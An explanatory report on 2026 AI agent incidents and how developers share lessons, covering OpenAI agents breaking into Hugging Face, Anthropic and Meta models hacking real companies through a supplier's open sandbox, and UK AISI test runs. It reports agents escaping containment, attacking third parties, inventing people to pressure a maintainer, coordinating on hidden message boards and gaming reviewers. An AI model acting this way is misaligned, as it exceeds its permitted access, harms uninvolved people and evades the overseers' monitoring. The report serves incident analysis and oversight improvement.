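# How AI developers can avoid repeating one another's agent failures: incident reporting, disclosure and oversight

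## What is an AI agent incident, and how can one developer's lesson reach another?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a goal that takes many steps by itself, such as running code, opening websites and sending messages, and uses the results to choose its next step. An AI agent incident is, roughly, an event in which such a system causes harm or acts on computers it has no permission to use. In 2026, agents from several of the companies that train the most capable models did this while the companies were still testing them. Aviation, healthcare and other hazardous industries collect reports of accidents and near misses so that organisations can learn from one another's failures. AI developers have only begun to build channels for sharing such reports, and people still disagree about which events developers should report.

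### Agents, evaluations and sandboxes

If someone wants the cheapest train ticket to Leeds on Friday, a chatbot can explain how to look for it, while an AI agent can open a browser, search the railway's site, compare fares, fill in the form and pay with a saved card. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) define agents by this kind of autonomous interaction with the world. They also point out that an agent includes tools and "scaffolding" as well as a model. Scaffolding is the ordinary program code that gives the model its instructions and carries out the actions it produces.

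Before selling this agent, the developer tests how well it works and how it goes wrong. A test of what a model can do or tends to do is called an evaluation. To avoid buying real tickets, engineers build a copy of the railway's site with imaginary trains and put it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from the internet and other systems. Now suppose someone has left one connection to the outside open, and the copied site crashes halfway through the test. The agent still has its goal, so it tries other routes to the railway, finds the real site and buys a real ticket. Someone has to pay for that ticket, even though no customer has used the product yet.

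The example is mild because the task is mild. Developers also test whether models can break into computers, because they need to know this to design safeguards for the released version. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common form of test, the "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model is given a made-up scenario and has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An agent that gets out of such a test goes on to break into real systems.

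Developers also switch off some safeguards for these tests. OpenAI explains in its technical report on a break-in by its own models that it runs such evaluations without the classifiers that guard its public products (separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity), to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic gives the same reason but adds that the practice is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Safety during a test therefore depends on containing a less restrained version of a model, often one that nobody knows well yet. In July 2026 OpenAI's containment failed, and agents running mainly on a prototype that the company never meant to release broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data.

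Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such incidents into flaws in the system itself, such as in its training; circumstances, such as the task and the tools; and errors in how the agent interprets its situation or acts on it. The stray train ticket has at least two causes, the open connection and the agent's failure to distinguish a real shop from a copy. A report that names the open connection is much more useful to other developers than one that says only that the model was "overeager", because they can check their own systems for an open connection right away, while the vaguer report gives them nothing to check.

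### Where an incident begins

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, counts near misses as incidents. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard".

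Neither definition requires a released product. Perset and Aranda state that development can cause harm before a system is in wide use, although their example is copyright infringement in training, not a break-in. Both organisations list the Hugging Face intrusion as an incident. The AI Incident Database records it as *Incident 1604*, and the OECD's monitor records it in an AI-written entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The two organisations differ on events in which nobody was harmed.

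For those events Atherton and McGregor have a test. A near harm counts if the AI system helped to create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system stopped it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power passes the test. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the built-in safeguard did its job. Neither organisation has ruled on train tickets, but their rules would probably sort the ticket agent's possible mishaps like this:

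| What happens during the test | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a real ticket on a stranger's card | Incident | Incident |
| The agent tries to pay, and the bank happens to block the card | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| The agent looks for a way out, and the sandbox's own firewall stops it | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| The agent books the wrong imaginary train | Usually outside the archive | Usually neither |

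When a firewall blocks an agent that is searching for a way out, developers with weaker firewalls would want to know, but incident collections can easily miss such a case. Atherton and McGregor presume against listing failures that stay inside testing, which is sensible for an archive of public harms. The OECD's hazard category could in principle include the firewall case. But OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor finds events by scanning news coverage, and a blocked attempt inside a company's test network seldom makes the news. Even with public reports, people find it hard to distinguish harm from near misses. An early classification by the AI Incident Database labelled 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

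Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find this split across the whole field. Most policy definitions, including that of a "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act, require harm to have occurred, while some broader ones include harm that could have happened. The researchers also find no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), although mature high-risk industries treat collecting them as a normal part of detection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the threshold, which it calls the "level of risk materialization", as one of seven design choices, alongside the policy goal. The OECD's threshold works well for measuring damage but comes too late for preventing repeats, since a near miss and a disaster can have the same cause and differ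 only in luck. To prevent repeats, it makes more sense to count as an incident any event in which an AI system caused harm or acted on systems it had no permission to use, and to collect near misses as well.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Once a company knows of an incident, it can use that knowledge in several ways, which people often confuse. The Frontier Model Forum tries to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

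| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, by a deadline | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

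When the ticket agent gets out, response means cutting the connection and refunding the cardholder, reporting means submitting the regulator's form, and sharing means telling engineers at other companies which connection to check, through a channel already set up for that purpose.

Of these, only information sharing is meant to pass a lesson from one developer to another. A company can report an incident exactly as the law requires without the report going any further than the government. It can also respond quickly and well without any rival hearing of the incident. A published technical report, such as OpenAI's on the Hugging Face intrusion, doesn't fit neatly into any column because a single event prompts it, as with incident reporting, but anybody can read it.

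The Frontier Model Forum would generally leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad mandatory triggers would bury serious reports under minor ones, and that companies will share less if joining a sharing forum exposes them to reporting duties. Both worries are plausible, though they come from a body that represents the companies that would have to report. The drawback of its proposal is that other developers would learn about near misses, which give warning before anyone is harmed, only when a company chose to share them.

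### Six steps from one developer to another

Workplace safety researchers have long treated learning from incidents as a sequence. Drupsteen-Sint (2014), in *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, divides it into 13 steps in five phases (acquiring information, investigating and analysing, planning interventions, intervening, and evaluating) and finds that even a minor problem at one step impedes every later step. *Designing System Reforms* describes several models with the same property.

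Those models describe how a lesson moves within a single organisation. The route between competitors is longer and has six steps: detection, escalation inside the company, investigation, disclosure, delivery to other developers, and a change in their practice.

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, are testing agents that buy tickets. Both use sandboxes with the same off-the-shelf gateway. By default, the gateway leaves a path to the internet open. In March, Alder's agent buys forty real tickets.

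Perhaps nobody at Alder notices. The purchases are in the logs, but the test finished normally and no one reads the logs of a normal test. Automated alarms are of limited help. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Escalation fails if an engineer does notice but gets the tickets refunded and restarts the test without telling anyone who has the authority to stop the others.

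Suppose the news does reach the security team. The team decides that the agent was too persistent, has it retrained, and never looks at the gateway. According to Ezell and colleagues, a proper investigation needs the agent's activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and details of the tools. Public databases usually lack the sensitive parts, such as the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Outsiders therefore can't investigate properly unless the developer gives them access.

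Suppose instead that Alder finds the faulty setting, but its lawyers advise against disclosing it. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, lists fear, blame and anxiety about reputation and legal proceedings among the barriers to learning. Or Alder might publish only a statement that an agent "exceeded its test environment". Birch would then know that something went wrong at Alder, but not that a faulty setting caused it.

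Even if Alder discloses everything, Birch may not act on it. The report may reach Birch's policy staff but not the people who configure its sandboxes. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this gap, where information fails to arrive because nobody has the job of receiving it or acting on it. Or the right engineers may read the report and agree with it, but postpone the fix until after the next launch. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* observes that spreading word of an incident does not always change what people do. Drupsteen-Sint found bottlenecks mostly in planning improvements and in the evaluation afterwards, so many organisations made little use of what they had learned from their investigations. Her evidence comes largely from industrial and construction firms, and AI companies may have other weak spots.

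In every one of these versions, Birch's agent buys forty tickets of its own in April.

Because a lesson must pass through all six steps, it can often be lost even when each step usually works. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the lesson would get through about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At 80% per step, it would get through about 26% of the time, and making disclosure certain would raise that only to about 33%. These rates are invented, and real steps are not independent (a company that neglects its logs probably neglects escalation too). Still, whether a single reform such as a duty to disclose would stop repeats depends on how well the other five steps work.

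Birch does have the advantage of studying somebody else's incident. OSHwiki notes that a company in the middle of its own incident has little time and may choose a poor remedy, whereas one studying another company's can compare systems and set priorities. How much Birch gains depends on how broadly it applies the lesson. In OSHwiki's example, a faulty valve causes an incident, and the firm can fit another valve of the same model, choose a better type, or improve the audits that should have caught the fault. Similarly, Birch can change one gateway setting or look for every path out of every sandbox it runs.

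A developer can also do a look-back review, a search of its own past records for the failure another company has disclosed. Anthropic did one after OpenAI's announcement in July 2026. It searched old test records for any sign that a model had reached the internet, and found intrusions that a search for OpenAI's exact flaw would have missed because they had a different cause.

### Three kinds of repetition

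If Alder's agent gets out again in June by the same path, Alder has repeated its own failure. The fault lies in detection, escalation or investigation, or in a repair that Alder never finished. Disclosure and delivery are not at fault, because the lesson did not have to reach another developer.

Birch's forty tickets are a case of another developer repeating a failure with the same cause. To prevent this kind of repetition, the lesson has to pass all six steps, and finding out why it did not requires examining what happened inside both companies.

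Several developers can also fail because they share a faulty supplier. Say that Alder, Birch and a third company all hire one testing firm, and the firm's sandbox has a hole. That one fault can cause what the public sees as three incidents. The quickest remedy is for the firm to close the hole and tell all its customers at once. Something similar happened in 2026. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular described breaches by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as parts of the same issue.

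A second failure shows that a lesson did not reach another developer only if the lesson was available before that failure. By Constantin's account, the breaches happened in May and Irregular told the developers in late July, so the cluster alone does not show that anyone ignored a rival's warning. Companies that learn well from one another could still fail together because of a shared supplier.

Incident records do not distinguish between these cases. Atherton and McGregor use the term "variant" for a new event with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harms. Alder's second escape would qualify, but Birch's would not, because Birch runs a different system. Birch's escape would enter the database as a separate incident with at most a link to Alder's. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The number of incidents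 is therefore a poor measure of how often lessons fail to reach other developers. Measuring that would require establishing, for each pair of events, whether the cause was the same and who knew about it before the second event.

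## Did AI developers repeat one another's failures in 2026?

AI developers mostly did not repeat one another's failures in 2026, if a repeat means that a developer could have known about a rival's failure and then had the same one. Nobody has documented a clear case. However, a fault at one testing company let models from at least three developers into strangers' computers, and nobody noticed for months. The closest thing to a missed warning came at a British government institute, which began a risky test four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own break-in.

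The public learned of these events out of order, which is the only reason some of them look like repeats.

### What came out between July and October

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the live production systems that Hugging Face's customers use. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*. ComplexDiscovery notes that Hugging Face's security team had detected the activity on its own and begun to contain it before OpenAI's announcement. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) later cited an outside estimate that about 700 agents took part. In September Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more traces of the agents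 on other websites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July, leaving links to help one another with their tasks.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its past hacking tests. It halted all such tests the same day, and by 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic published them on 30 July and dated the earliest to April. In the worst, a made-up target company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before the registry's security removed it. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000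 targets, broke into one company's application, worked out that the company was real, and stopped. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of publication had noticed nothing.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, the oldest, which it dates to January 2026 and attributes to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The testing company Irregular had built all four tests.

Four more disclosures followed within two days in early August. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, and that Irregular had told it about the break-in on 29 July. The same day, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, published its *Incident Report*. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19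 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

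Meta was the next to disclose an incident, on 5 August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access and that the model had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to Meta, but the AI Incident Database notes that Meta had not confirmed this publicly.

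The fourth disclosure concerned Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Frontier Security, an American firm, was testing it in sandbox software from UK AISI when the model escaped through a network misconfiguration, according to RANE (2026). It found the test's answers online and read them. Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic models, it did not hack any third party, as Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* points out.

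The reported number of security incidents jumped on 26 September, when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an exclusive for Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of them. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, according to Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, a commentary on the Axios story. The total depends heavily on what counts as one incident. Fortune describes agents requesting one Vanderbilt University web page tens of thousands of times, which someone could count as one incident or as very many. Mills's figure is best read as a measure of how much material the companies had yet to sort through, not as an estimate of the number of break-ins.

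On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a batch of unintended actions on real websites. It had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform small tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on 18 July the model submitted a made-up tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic also disclosed that other Claude models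 had exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that was available only for a fee.

The table puts the cases roughly in the order in which they happened.

| Developer and test | Happened | Found | Found by | Disclosed | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in an Irregular test | January | August | Anthropic | September | Internet connection open by mistake |
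| Anthropic, in three Irregular tests | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | 30 July | Internet connection open by mistake |
| OpenAI, in an Irregular test | Probably May | By 29 July | Irregular | 4 August | Internet connection open by mistake; fictional target had a real company's name |
| Meta, in an Irregular test | Before 30 July, probably May | Not published | Not published | 5 August | Internet connection open by mistake |
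| OpenAI, in its own test (Hugging Face) | July, with related activity from May | Before 21 July | Hugging Face, independently of OpenAI | 21 July | Agents used an unknown software flaw to leave the sandbox |
| Anthropic, in its own test (police tip) | 18 July | By 7 October | Anthropic | 9 October | Agent worked on live websites under incomplete instructions |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, in a UK AISI test | 25–28 July | 28 July | UK AISI | 4 August | Internet access on purpose, without live monitoring |
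| Moonshot, in a Frontier Security test | Not published | Not published | Frontier Security | 5 August | Network misconfiguration in the sandbox |

### Irregular and the open connection

Half the rows in the table involve one supplier, Irregular. It builds simulated company networks, tests models' ability to attack them and reports how far the models get, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the models in these tests were told they had no internet access, but they did have access. A model that left the simulation and reached a real company therefore had some reason to think the company was simulated too.

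In July Anthropic relied heavily on this point and described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (how far its conduct matches what its developers intend). By September it had withdrawn much of that claim. When its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the network was real, the model mostly kept attacking. They concluded that the models had been biased towards deciding that the internet was fake, and reckless in pursuing the task. A developer that had read only the July version would have checked its network settings but not addressed its model's behaviour.

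Even the cause of the network fault is unclear. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding with its partner in one place and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about in another. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, states that internet access "was enabled in the environment" and argues that realistic tests sometimes need it. Probably one company believed that the test had no internet access while the other had deliberately included it. Any developer can guard against this by asking the supplier whether a test has internet access and then trying the connection, but it first has to work out what happened from two separate documents.

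Nobody noticed these attacks for months because they happened during hacking tests, in which models' intended attacks fill the logs and constantly set off ordinary alarms. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Anthropic first counted six incident runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Still, nobody was watching these runs, even though each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

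Irregular also maintains that all the cases its customers disclosed after 30 July are "the same underlying issue", came from a single test scenario, and are not really separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed, telling The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*).

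Irregular is about half right. OpenAI's case matches Anthropic's worst one, since both involved a fictional company whose name belonged to a real website. But Anthropic describes its first three incidents as coming from three different scenarios, and only one of them resulted from a name match. All the cases involved the open connection, but only some shared a scenario. The difference matters to customers because a single faulty scenario could be retired, whereas if the connection was open more widely, someone would have to review every test run in that environment since January.

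### When Meta's breach happened

Irregular described Meta's case, too, as the same environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI model hacked a real company during a safety test* (2026). On a quick reading, Meta appears to have repeated a failure that Anthropic had already disclosed.

Meta's breach almost certainly came before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, and probably before OpenAI's as well. Meta has not published the date of the breach, but Irregular states that it fixed the fault before Anthropic's disclosure, so any breach through it must have happened earlier. Constantin's account, which adds Google to the list of affected developers, puts the shared breaches in May. On 4 August, a day before Meta said anything in public, OpenAI mentioned that Irregular had already told it about related incidents at other labs.

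Most of this evidence comes from Irregular, and outsiders cannot check it. Irregular has an interest in presenting what happened as a single old problem that has been resolved. But no published evidence points to a later date. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 5 August, which is when Meta disclosed it. Sorting the database by date would therefore make it look as if Meta had ignored a warning.

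### Which cases count as repeats?

Six of the eight rows describe events that happened, or almost certainly happened, before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. They are the four rows of Irregular tests, the Hugging Face break-in and the false police tip. No report from a rival about this run of break-ins could have prevented them, because there was none to read. The Hugging Face case had a further obstacle, since a warning about open connections would not have closed a software flaw that nobody knew existed. (OpenAI had missed warnings of its own, which is a separate problem.)

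The Irregular cases were the fault of a shared supplier, but they were still avoidable. The first known breach happened in January, and others followed in April and, by Constantin's dating, in May. If Anthropic or Irregular had looked closely at the January run, they could have shut the connection months before OpenAI's and Meta's models went through it. Anthropic does not say whether the January misconfiguration was identical to the later ones, but the supplier and the kind of mistake were the same. Neither company detected the January breach, and detection is the first of the six steps in passing a lesson between developers. A law requiring disclosure would have made no difference in January, because neither company knew it had anything to disclose.

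UK AISI's case is harder to classify as a repeat. Its immediate cause was different, since the institute had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could download tools. But the runs took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's announcement and after Anthropic had halted its own hacking tests. The software flaw in OpenAI's announcement had no bearing on a test with deliberate internet access, but the announcement also showed that an agent in a hacking test may attack uninvolved parties to finish its task. The institute admits that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Four days is not long for a public announcement to reach the people who configure a test, so this looks more like a missed chance to learn from OpenAI's failure than a repeat of it.

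Anthropic had a better warning, but it was still private. On 24 July the company knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. The next day UK AISI began running Mythos 5 with live internet access and Anthropic's filters against hacking switched off. Anthropic lists Irregular and the three affected organisations as the parties it notified on 27 July. It published its findings on 30 July, two days after the institute's alarm went off. Three days to confirm a finding and tell the victims is quick by ordinary standards, but a two-line message on 24 July to everyone else testing the model might have stopped most of the 17 actions.

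The Kimi K3 incident could be a true repeat, since it involved an unintended route to the internet during a security test, like the one Anthropic had described on 30 July. Frontier Security announced its case six days later, but without the date of the test, nobody can tell whether the firm had time to act on Anthropic's account. Frontier Security blames the model's lack of guardrails, while UK AISI blames how the tester configured the software, as Callahan reports. If UK AISI is right, other users of the same software should check their settings now. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), written by an AI system, adds to the confusion by placing the tests in the UK.

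The false police tip resembles the other incidents only in that a model did something unwelcome on a real website. The agent didn't have to escape, because Anthropic had sent it to live pages, and the fault was in its instructions. The case matters mainly because the police force did not hear about it until October. Anthropic began searching its records five days after the tip, and by September it had covered hundreds of millions of them and reported no further cases as severe as its four break-ins. That may well be true, since a spam tip is far less serious than a stolen database. But a search that ranks events by severity can miss less serious ones like this.

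These distinctions may be too fine. Apart from the network settings, much the same thing keeps happening. An agent cannot finish its task by the intended route, it has some way out, and nobody is watching live. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude could not reach its simulated target and went looking elsewhere. In the January case, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. UK AISI found that a faulty prompt had led agents in some runs to believe that no legitimate solution existed, though some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Despite those exceptions, this pattern is the lesson from the series that developers could most easily apply elsewhere, because using it requires no knowledge of Irregular's network. By this broader standard, the developers did repeat one another's failure several times, though nearly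 always before any of them had described it.

These judgments all rest on published cases. Tens of thousands of episodes were still under review in late September, and some of them may be true repeats.

### What OpenAI's announcement set off

Anthropic's review is the clearest effect of disclosure in 2026. Anthropic says it began the review because of OpenAI's announcement, and the dates support this. It might eventually have found the incidents anyway, but the oldest had already gone unnoticed for six months.

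Anthropic told the supplier, Irregular, about the fault on 27 July. Irregular had not known about the open connection either, and it told OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI therefore learned of another break-in by its own models eight days after disclosing one, and that disclosure had started the search that led to the discovery. Irregular says it had fixed the fault by 30 July. Companies that had not noticed the break-ins learned of them and could change their passwords.

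Look-back reviews then spread. Anthropic urged other labs to carry out similar ones, Irregular went through its logs, and UK AISI began auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it might have missed. Anthropic also built exercises that recreate parts of its own and other companies' incidents, including a situation modelled on the Hugging Face attack, and ran its newer models through them. In the exercise based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the setup makes these rates hard to interpret. Still, Anthropic changed its practice because of what happened at a rival, which is the last of the six steps and the one that outsiders can seldom observe.

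The reviews also have limits. Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, so it used an AI agent to gather the records for its first search, and the agent missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing batch, which included the January case, the earliest of all, in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in the first search. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to read, and this turned up no further break-in of comparable severity.

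## Why did early warnings inside developers not stop these incidents, and what has been changed?

OpenAI's staff saw its agents breaking the rules three times in the seven weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Each time, they dealt with the immediate problem, and the tests either continued or restarted within days. Anthropic's staff had no such warnings because hardly anyone was watching its tests as they ran. Both companies have since expanded live monitoring, and Anthropic's monitor can end a run by itself. In late August 2026, OpenAI was still working out who should have the authority to stop a run.

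### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

In May, OpenAI was training new research models, and some of the tasks depended on files that the agents had no permitted way to reach. The agents looked for other routes. They began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software, and by 26 May some had used the same server to get onto the internet. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report.

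OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told. The leaders who handled a later incident, on 5 July, did not know about the message board. Whoever was running the training could presumably have paused it, and a pause would have done more good in May than later. The agents that broke out in July ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board was open. Serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over one of that model's training runs, and by July OpenAI had both a leaky server and a model that had practised using it.

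The general danger was also known. In the same month, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping sandboxes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had contributed models and non-public information to the report, according to The Decoder.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, the hacking test that later led to the Hugging Face break-in. They found that agents were using a server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

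OpenAI gives no reason for this advice and does not say who made the final decision. The staff probably considered the alert explained once they knew that the activity came from a hacking test and not from an intruder. Knowing this did not settle whether the agents were still confined to the test. The agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, which responders apparently did not discover until July.

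Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. This time the responders found the administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. This was sound security work, but it did not change the agents. Alder, the hypothetical developer, made the opposite mistake when it retrained its agent but never looked at the gateway. Rebuilding the server also happened to wipe the message board. On-call staff had come across the board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge did not know it had existed, so they had no reason to ask why agents in separate tests were working together to get out.

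Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. ExploitGym still included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents stuck on tasks like these were the most likely to look for a way around them. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a new route.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed for the next eleven days. In that time, roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' chains of thought in most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs. But OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the case, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that it was not running them on these tests.

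Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible, and it went off only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched ones its attacker had taken. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it would probably have made the connection soon.

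OpenAI conceded in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary published the same day that they "should have". The evidence better supports "should have", because by the end of June the company's own responders knew that agents were communicating with one another and moving through the network, and they let the test continue.

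Almost everything known about who knew what comes from OpenAI. METR's review did not cover the company's internal response. More may come out through the courts or regulators. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Anthropic's unwatched tests

At Anthropic, the failure came earlier, before there was any alarm to escalate. The company assumed that its supplier's test environment was sealed and did not check. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

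Those transcripts contained warnings. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it later concluded that the internet it was using was fake. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was a real company. Anyone reading either transcript live would have had hours to stop the run.

In early April, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to harden its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July took place that same month. But the effort concentrated on Anthropic's own systems, and the company concedes that it overlooked evaluations, above all those in suppliers' environments. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House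 of Representatives, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism is fair, and the January case strengthens it, because Anthropic's first search missed that case too.

Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training environments that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company did act on a faint signal in February, when it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. It took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its rewards, discarded three days of training and changed the environments. Losing only three days of training must have made that decision easier than stopping a large test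 because of one odd alert.

After the July disclosures, Anthropic followed what it calls a "blameless postmortem culture", in which reviewers look for faults in the system rather than culprits. This is a good way to get people to admit what they saw, but reviewers should still be able to say whose job each check was. Anthropic lists several things that it and its supplier could have done, such as testing the connection before each evaluation and reading the logs more thoroughly, but doesn't say which company was responsible for which. Other developers can copy these checks, but the account doesn't help them decide whom to put in charge of each one.

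### Who can stop a test now?

OpenAI's monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions, and page safety, security and research staff at any hour when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, by contrast, someone had to make the case for stopping. If agents repeated what they did on 27 June, tracing the activity to a hacking test would no longer be enough reason to let it continue, because the agents really would be roaming the network and the alert would not be a false positive.

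On 19 July, a pause at the half-hour limit would have prevented agents from stealing secrets from OpenAI's secrets store. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, so the tests would have been paused at 12:33. According to the timeline, agents read 956 secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the security tool itself. They later took administrator control of a research cluster, before responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

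As OpenAI describes it, however, this rule applies to alerts from the new chain-of-thought monitoring, so it would not cover alerts like those of 27 June and 19 July, which came from an ordinary security tool. OpenAI plans a set of severity levels that would cover both kinds of signal and set the response to each. Its technical report lists these levels under "Changes made", along with named response teams and rules on who may pause or restart work, but most of the text under that heading describes what OpenAI "will" do or "is developing".

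The table gives the position as the two companies described it in August 2026.

| Remedy | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
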